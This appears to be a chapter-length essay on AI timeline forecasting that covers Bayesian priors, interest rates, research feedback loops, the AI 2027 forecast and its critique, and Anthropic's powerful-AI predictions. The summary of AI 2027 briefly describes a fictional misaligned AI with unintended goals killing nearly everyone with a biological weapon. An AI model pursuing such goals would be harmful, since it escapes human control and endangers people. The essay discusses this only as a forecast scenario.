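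Forecasts from extreme models need further shrinking because people choose which models to talk about. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the highest of several estimates will usually be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose that true growth will be 3% and ten economists build models whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten forecasts, which is probably the one we will hear about, will average about 18%.

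### Thin and heavy tails

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment on Karnofsky's post that rough estimates need adjusting, but said the prior should not be a normal distribution in cases like Pascal's mugging. Changing the prior's shape greatly changes the result in the growth example.

The Cauchy distribution has a peak like the normal distribution's, but its tails fall off much more slowly. A Cauchy prior centred on 3% with a scale of 1 percentage point puts half of its probability between 2% and 4%, so a forecaster who holds it also expects ordinary growth. But after seeing the same model, she gives a 29% chance of growth above 15% and an 8% chance of growth above 30%.

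| Prior, centred on 3% | Error of the model that gives 30% | Chance of growth above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | practically zero |
| Normal | Cauchy | practically zero |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 9% |
| Cauchy | Normal | 29% |

The two forecasters who accept a normal error nearly agree on how strong the evidence is. The model multiplies the odds of growth above 15% by about 12 for the forecaster with the normal prior and by about 15 for the other. But the first started from odds of about 1 in 10³³ and the second from a probability of 2.6%. Arguing about the model wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about how likely extreme growth was before they saw the model.

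*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on conflicts between priors and data. In general, when the two disagree strongly, the estimate mostly follows the one with the lighter tail. If both are normal, the estimate is a compromise that may fit neither. If the model had given 60% with the same error, the forecaster with the normal prior would have moved to 3.6%, while the one with the Cauchy prior would have been more than 99% sure of growth above 15%. With a normal prior and a Cauchy error, the estimate mostly follows the prior and stays at about 3.1%. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs don't cover models as complex as the ones statisticians routinely use.

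Whether a growth forecast should use a normal or a heavy-tailed prior depends partly on what is being forecast. The Cauchy prior is clearly wrong for growth in single years, since it would put world growth above 15% in two or three years of every century. But the normal prior is too confident about how growth might change permanently. In Roodman's data the growth rate has risen about a hundredfold since 5000 BCE, and someone in 1400 who expected growth to stay close to 0.3% forever would have ruled out modern growth rates. A heavy-tailed prior is therefore more sensible for a forecast to 2100, though nothing in the data supports setting its scale to 1.

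The distribution of a growth model's errors should also have a heavy tail. The 1960 equation missed the population of 2010 by 60% and predicted an infinite population in 2026, and no normal distribution allows for errors like that. The third row of the table is therefore the most realistic. In that row, the model raises the chance of growth above 15% from 2.6% to 9%.

Roodman's model may be almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. World output up to 2019 would have looked the same either way, so the model's likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. It is better evidence about what would happen if AI did replace them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI replaces workers by 2100, and a 30% chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Her probability of both is 12%. If Roodman's long record of acceleration persuades her to raise the 30% to 50%, that probability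 rises to 20%, but she still needs evidence about AI to estimate the 40%.

### Growth figures, interest rates and bets

Forecasters can check some of these forecasts before 2100. Official growth figures are the most direct test, and they already count against the curve that reaches infinity in 2047. They are much weaker evidence about AI because, under Davidson's argument, growth would not accelerate until AI can replace most workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. People who forecast explosive growth in the 2050s and people who forecast none would both have expected roughly these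 answers.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether the AI turns out well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

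We can estimate how large the effect should be. Suppose that lenders put no value on money they would receive after explosive growth or extinction. If the chance of either within T years is p, a bond that repays in T years loses a fraction p of its value, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

A 50% chance of transformative AI within thirty years raises the thirty-year yield by 2.3 percentage points. A 20% chance raises it by 0.7 points, which changes in government borrowing or retirement saving could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain, but they are compatible with a probability of 10% or 20%. Shorter loans are more informative about nearer dates. A 20% chance within ten years would add 2.2 points to a ten-year yield.

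The theory may also be too simple. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. But if it brought new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people might want to save as much as possible now.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes instead that AI will shift workers' income to whoever is already wealthy when it arrives. In his main scenarios, competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates are far lower, so either investors don't expect such a future or they wouldn't respond to it as he assumes.

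Another way to test investors' expectations is to see how they react to news. Long-term US yields fell on average after the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024, although Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer. There were only a few releases, and other news moved yields in the same weeks.

Even a perfect measure of investors' beliefs would tell us only what they believe. Suppose there is a 70% chance that rates would be this low if explosive growth were coming within thirty years, because investors might not see it coming, and a 90% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.8, which lowers a forecaster's probability from 20% to 16%. (Both percentages are guesses, but anyone who wants to draw a stronger conclusion from interest rates has to defend a much lower first one.)

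Bets follow the same logic as interest rates. Money may be worth little to the winner after explosive growth, so a person who expects such growth should ask for payment now and promise to repay more later if it doesn't happen. Suppose a sceptic pays her $1,000 in 2026, and she owes him $3,000 in 2045 unless annual growth has exceeded 30% at least once by then. If she could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, she should accept only if she thinks explosive growth is more than about 51% likely. Such a bet shows which beliefs two people will risk money on, and it forces them to agree in advance on how to settle the question.

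A person who reposted the economist Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report offers bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, or against what they supposedly imply. We can't conclude much if few people accept, because someone who expects explosive growth may still dislike the odds or be able to borrow more cheaply from a bank.

### Feedback in AI research

By 2026 economists could measure parts of the research loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether progress in AI could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

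return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been tripling every year. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes researchers at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

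Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't clearly help programmers. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they claimed, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, well below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very probably too high, in which case each point added less than 9%.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became useful quite suddenly. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the return on those points was already 15%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has probably been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold may also have changed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is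 now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With a gain of 9% per point, this model implies that progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without the loop, and then stays at that speed. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain acceleration. With a gain of 13% per point, progress would become more than six times as fast, so fairly small errors in the estimated gain greatly change the predicted speed.

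*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also warns against judging the loop by speed alone. In its model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can start amplifying itself before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also stop amplifying itself as research becomes harder. Companies that share improvements can together pass the threshold for self-amplification even if none would alone. Calculations based on one company's staff would miss this.

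Faster AI research does not necessarily lead to faster economic growth, because AI may improve most at tasks that are easy to check. Even within AI research, a step that AI does not improve can limit overall progress. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one, training still requires half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that may fade. They also mention political resistance, such as the local opposition in the United States that led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

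Some forecasts about this loop will resolve fairly soon. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

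## AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is the best-known forecast built on a feedback loop in AI research. It is a story about how AI might surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two colleagues, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

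In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI to do AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In early 2027, AI can do almost all of the company's programming, and China steals a copy of the AI. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and its AI, which has goals that nobody intended, kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and builds AI that it can control.

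### The year in the title

None of the authors thought AI would probably match top human experts by 2027. When they published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year.

When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its mode, the single most likely year, comes before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to 2026, 17% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 51% thinly over the following decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is early 2030, and she is 83% sure that the event won't happen in 2027.

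Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, but it moved to 2028 during the writing. Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, that the authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that there is about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* thought the title was a serious mistake because, by the authors' own beliefs, their warning would probably look false just before people needed it.

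In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. Some miscalculated the delay by comparing his old mode with a new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### Doublings that take less and less time

The dates rest partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of programming tasks and tests AI on the same tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 15 minutes.

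Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". This is AI that does all the programming in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Lifland thought this would require a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

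They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, then judged whether that pace would last. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time and 10% to doublings that take longer and longer. He put the remaining 45% on an accelerating curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's probabilities, in the same order, were 50%, 10% and 40%.

On the accelerating curve, the first n doublings take

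4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total stays below 45 months however large n is, so infinitely many doublings fit between March 2025 and December 2028. The curve reaches infinity in December 2028, as the population curve of 1960 does on its own date.

For the first year or two, the accelerating curve looks much like a constant one. Five doublings take the horizon from 15 minutes to 8 hours. They need 18.4 months on the accelerating curve and 22.5 months at a constant pace. The table also includes a slightly faster constant pace, with a doubling every 3.7 months. (A working year is about 2,000 hours.)

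| Date | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 3.7 months | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| September 2026 | 4.3 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | about 220 hours | about 10,000 hours |
| December 2028 | 256 hours | about 1,200 hours | infinite |

Suppose METR had measured a horizon of exactly 8 hours in September 2026, and that its measurements are typically off by a factor of two. The likelihood ratio favouring the accelerating curve over a doubling every 4.5 months would be about 1.5, which would move Lifland's equal weights on the two to about 60% for the accelerating curve and 40% for steady doubling. Against a doubling every 3.7 months, which is within the range of 2.5 to 9 months that Lifland and Jurkovic thought plausible, the ratio would be 1. The accelerating curve and the 3.7-month curve give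 the same horizon for September 2026, but eighteen months later they would differ by a factor of 45.

The choice of curve also affects how much the target matters. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, growing from Jurkovic's target to Lifland's takes another 28 months, but on the accelerating curve it takes less than eight.

Lifland and Jurkovic then assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which makes every curve, including the "constant" one, reach the superhuman coder sooner. With everything included, both got a median of 2027. A second model, which added estimates of what AI would still lack after mastering a research benchmark, gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Lifland distrusted the models enough to put his own median at 2030, and Jurkovic put his at 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch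 arrived at 2033.

### The critique

titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* appeared in June 2025. Its author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, had read the code as well as the text and found the case for the accelerating curve weak.

One argument for the curve was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if the delays have been shrinking, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against the curve. Another argument was that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019. The faster rate was based on few data points, and a one-time gain from training AI to work as an agent would have looked the same.

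The third argument was that moving from week-long to year-long projects may take fewer new skills than moving from hour-long tasks to week-long projects. According to the critique, however, an amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes real experience. AI also has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from than short ones.

The accelerating curve reaches infinity after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction, regardless of today's horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can't do anything, so that early peak depended very little on METR's measurements.

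The curve depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction, it would reach infinity after 90 months instead of 45, and with 15%, after 30. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10% in every accelerating simulation. Lifland later said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he had set the figure crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable.

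The critique's last main point is that too many curves fit METR's eleven data points. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves that are almost indistinguishable over the data. One reaches infinity by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months then. The critique then compares six curves, including the second of these two, each with a plausible story behind it. Five reach Lifland's ten-year target, in mid-2026, at the end of 2026, in mid-2029, in mid-2031 and in 2035, and the sixth never does. The first date has passed without a superhuman coder. Either that curve was wrong or a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks isn't enough for a superhuman coder, and nobody has measured long enough horizons to tell which.

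The physicist also found that a graph the *AI 2027* team had shared widely did not come from their model. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. People had been comparing new AI systems with the graph's curve and treating a good match as support for *AI 2027*.

### Replies and repairs

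Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph and withdrew the argument about release delays, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said that nobody can forecast such things from data alone, that their model was the least bad one available, and that critics should try to build a better one.

Lifland's main argument for acceleration, which doesn't come from METR's data, starts from his expectation that AI will become better than the best humans at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then stay high however long the task, and its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite, so at some point growth must speed up. He and Jurkovic had themselves pointed out that METR counts absolute successes, so the horizon stays finite if even the best AI fails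 more often on longer tasks, as people do. The critic found an infinite horizon unreasonable in any case, since taken literally it means a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

Even if Lifland is right, his argument can't be used to pick a date. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with other intuitions could put the infinite horizon in 2045 and fit the past equally well. Lifland answered that this is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that they agree how to extend. In saying so, he conceded the critic's main point. The model's output follows from the two forecasters' intuitions and adds little evidence beyond them. In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

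The critic declined to offer an alternative forecast and is therefore harder to assess. If the data can't establish the accelerating curve, they can't establish a constant one either. A reader who rejects *AI 2027* for this reason should become less certain about the date, not confident that it is far away.

Some of the mistakes were ordinary bugs. Lifland and Jurkovic reported one in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about nine months too early. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, they meant their program to use a factor of 1.87, but it used 3.06 because it scaled up the whole factor instead of the part above 1.

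The critique had described a symptom of this bug six months earlier. The program's formula, when run backwards, gave a research speedup factor of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had slowed research by 40% that year. The intended formula can never fall below 1. A simple test against past years would probably have exposed the problem before publication.

Lifland had already lengthened the forecast once, in May 2025, when he let acceleration begin later in some simulations and allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. His median for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. A new model in December 2025 also accounted for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the old one, researchers who worked twice as fast always made progress twice as fast.

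The new model still depends on acceleration. Lifland thinks there is about a 90% chance that doublings get easier, though he now allows for a wide range of rates. One reader found that if doublings don't get easier, the model's forecast for full automation of coding is 2042.

### Grading the first year

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each measure's actual change with the change predicted in the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

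| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | a path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the forecast pace, or 0.66 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
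| Speed-up of AI research from AI | rising during 2025 | about where the scenario began |
| Computing power | continued rapid growth | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Overall, they found that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are weighted. They averaged within each category first and then across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and most of those scored high.

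The time horizon has two scores because of the misleading graph. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Nobody had drawn that second path when the scenario came out, so a strict grader would use 0.66, though the model did imply the path and its code was public. Even 1.04 is weak evidence for acceleration, because steady doubling at a slightly faster rate would have scored about the same.

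The best model's score on SWE-bench started at 72% and rose only about a fifth as much as AI 2027 predicted. Other forecasters were also too optimistic about the test. People who answered a separate survey on AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. The same people underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue that year by about half.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. It predicted AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that programmers would find them useful before the general public did. The authors expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now think the lead was two months at most.

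### A mistake about the starting point

The low score for research speed-up comes from a revised starting point. AI 2027 estimated that AI was already making research somewhat faster when the scenario was written. A few months later, METR's first trial found that the tools of early 2025 had slowed programmers down. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original starting estimate.

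An invented example shows how this affects the score. Suppose forecasters believe in January that AI speeds up research by 10%, and they predict 30% by December. They later learn that the true figure in January was zero, and they estimate 10% for December. AI's contribution has grown by 10 percentage points, half the growth they predicted. But their forecast started at 10%, so when they compare December with the forecast, they find no progress.

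The distinction matters because the authors use the overall pace to predict dates. They stretched the whole scenario to fit progress at 65% of its original pace, which puts the automation of coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching makes sense if progress is slow, but if the world merely started further back than the authors thought, the delay stays the same size. After about eight months at 65%, reality would be roughly three months behind the scenario. If progress then matched the scenario's pace, the delay would still be three months in 2027, and coding would be automated by the middle of that year.

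The real shortfall is probably a mixture of both, and one overall figure can't separate them. The authors acknowledged in their next grading that the correction makes "pace" a less natural measure for this item.

### Beyond sixteen hours

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough, so more data on time horizons may not show whether growth is accelerating. To estimate a model's horizon, METR plots the model's success rate against task length, fits an S-shaped curve, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate that crossing precisely, and one or two results on the longest tasks can change the estimate enormously.

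In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable figures above 16 hours. A model's 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon, so METR's figures become unreliable at about the point where the curves in the earlier table begin to separate. The curves differ widely at hundreds or thousands of hours, and METR has no suitable tasks of that length.

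Measuring task length by human completion time also causes problems. Some of the times are estimates, because nobody timed a person on the task. The others come only from people who succeeded, so if one expert in a hundred solved a problem in an hour and the rest gave up, it counts as a one-hour task. And most of METR's tasks are well specified and easy to score, while real research often isn't.

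Lifland has suggested a way to check for acceleration without longer tasks. If horizons are heading for infinity, success rates should fall less and less steeply as tasks get longer, and this flattening should show up among tasks METR already has. He said in the interview that it didn't seem to be happening yet, which is some evidence against acceleration so far, though he expects it to come later.

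Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that acceleration has already begun for software that is easy to test. AI can keep finding and correcting its own mistakes in such software, so a task's length matters less and less. If this is right, the horizon could become practically infinite for programs that a computer can check but stay short for research that needs judgement, and no single curve would fit both.

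### The forecasts in late 2026

By August 2026 the authors wanted to rely less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods are now used to forecast when a weaker milestone will arrive, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

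The simplest version of the speed-up method extrapolates the gain, which is the speed-up factor minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

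The five-month doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast and then, within seven months, 4 times as fast. The gain in speed rose from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the latest model had been unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. The forecast is again very sensitive to the estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. If the staff had been 1.5 times as fast at the first survey, the unadjusted doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

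Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. He described them as independent, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. He and his co-authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Like the twenty posts by programmers in an earlier section, the three results may provide little more evidence than one would.

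They also graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the badly missed ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. Their largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also doubted that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario by mid-2026.

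Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work moved later during 2025 and then came part of the way back. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, because of METR's trial and the corrections to the model, and to 2035 that November. By January 2026 his median was January 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030, almost where it had been in November 2020. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. Lifland agreed that the gap between their medians had hardly changed.

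These newer forecasts will be hard to score. They now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a new law or a company's decision to pause could leave them untested. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI.

The older forecast of a superhuman coder is easier to score because it has a deadline. Lifland's revised models of May 2025 gave a probability of roughly 25% to 40% that one would exist by the end of 2027. A 30% forecast, which is within that range, can be compared with a sceptic's 2%. If no superhuman coder exists by the deadline, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.70, or 1.4 in the sceptic's favour, and the 30% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.09. If one does exist, the ratio is 0.30/0.02, or 15 in Lifland's favour.

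## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

*AI 2027* came from people outside the AI companies. A month before its publication, Anthropic announced a similarly bold forecast that AI would reach the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027.

### What Anthropic said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first gave a date in October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. On 6 March 2025 the company sent policy recommendations to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The summary on its website was bolder. There Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out the mismatch in late 2025, in Redwood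 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, and can work alone on one task for days or weeks. It can also operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

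None of the three statements gave a probability. Amodei came closest to giving one in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, also from March 2025. He said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or perhaps four years. If we spread 75% evenly over four years, about 43% falls before July 2027.

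His later statements were less definite. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. He had given the same shortest wait in October 2024, so his earliest date was now about a year later. Soon afterwards, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him for a date in the interview *Dario Amodei*. Amodei was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. Because he gave even odds to a period ending in 2028 or 2029, his odds for the first half of 2027 must have been less than even.

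### Turning it into a question with an answer

Greenblatt wanted a version of the forecast that could fail. From Amodei's description he inferred that powerful AI could do three things:

- carry on AI research with practically no human help, at least as fast as people do it now;
- do practically all the remote work in scientific research and development at any given company, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

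If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but allows the first half to be charitable. The rule doesn't cover the case where AI passes the first test but fails the other two. The first test is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at the AI companies. Anthropic gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%.

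He knew of no Anthropic predictions for the intervening period except one about programming, covered below, so he used the timeline of *AI 2027* to work out what the company should expect. In that scenario, AI of about this level arrives in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that arrival. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by March 2027 left only 17 months, so the same progress would have to happen in about 60% of the time it takes in the scenario.

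| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | Engineering tasks AI usually completes alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does practically all the engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does practically all AI research | |
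| March 2027 | powerful AI | |

Each task length is the time a competent engineer at the company would need without special knowledge of the task. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, so December 2026 would look much like the March row.

### Why about 6%

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main argument was METR's trend in time horizons. If that trend continued, AI would complete half of METR's 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. He guessed that horizons on real work inside an AI company were about half as long, or roughly one working day, but the fast path requires AI to do all the engineering by then.

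Progress could beat the trend if AI sped up its own development. But Greenblatt estimates that even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. An accelerating curve like the one in *AI 2027* would have to turn sharply upwards within about two doublings. A breakthrough might also beat the trend, but he thinks breakthroughs that large come about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one within sixteen months is about 12%, and it would have to come early enough to matter.

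He had more sympathy for the objection that AI had gone from barely doing software engineering on its own to doing it decently in eighteen months, so another eighteen might be enough to automate it fully. The trend in time horizons also covered only a short period, and people might have noticed it only because it happened to look regular. For these reasons he gave a 15% chance that engineers at AI companies would be more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. But he thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away once engineering was automated.

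Greenblatt's 6% estimate already includes some deference to Amodei and others who expect powerful AI very soon. A reader who raises it on the assumption that Anthropic has inside knowledge would count the same evidence twice. Greenblatt still called 6% high enough to be very concerning, and thought powerful AI more likely than not within ten years.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made a related forecast with a much earlier deadline. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The 90 percent forecast was due by September 2025. The twelve-month forecast can hardly be wrong, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

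He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information assumed he meant all code and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but the estimate is far below the 90% he forecast.

Greenblatt read Amodei's forecast more charitably, as covering only Anthropic. He checked it in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. The table shows how much the answer depends on what counts as AI-written code.

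| Code that counts | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| All code everywhere | about 40% (Claude's estimate, 2025) |
| All code in finished products | 20–25% (Claude's estimate, 2025) |
| Code merged at Anthropic (accepted into its shared code) | about 50% (Greenblatt's estimate, October 2025) |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | closer to 90% than to 50% (Greenblatt's estimate, October 2025) |

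By then Amodei was already claiming success. In September he gave the figure as "70, 80, 90%". In a later interview he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when the interviewer restated this as 90% of all Anthropic's code, he answered "on many teams". Many journalists reported only the stronger claim. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple questions of fact, though he does trust precise figures in Anthropic's formal reports on new models.

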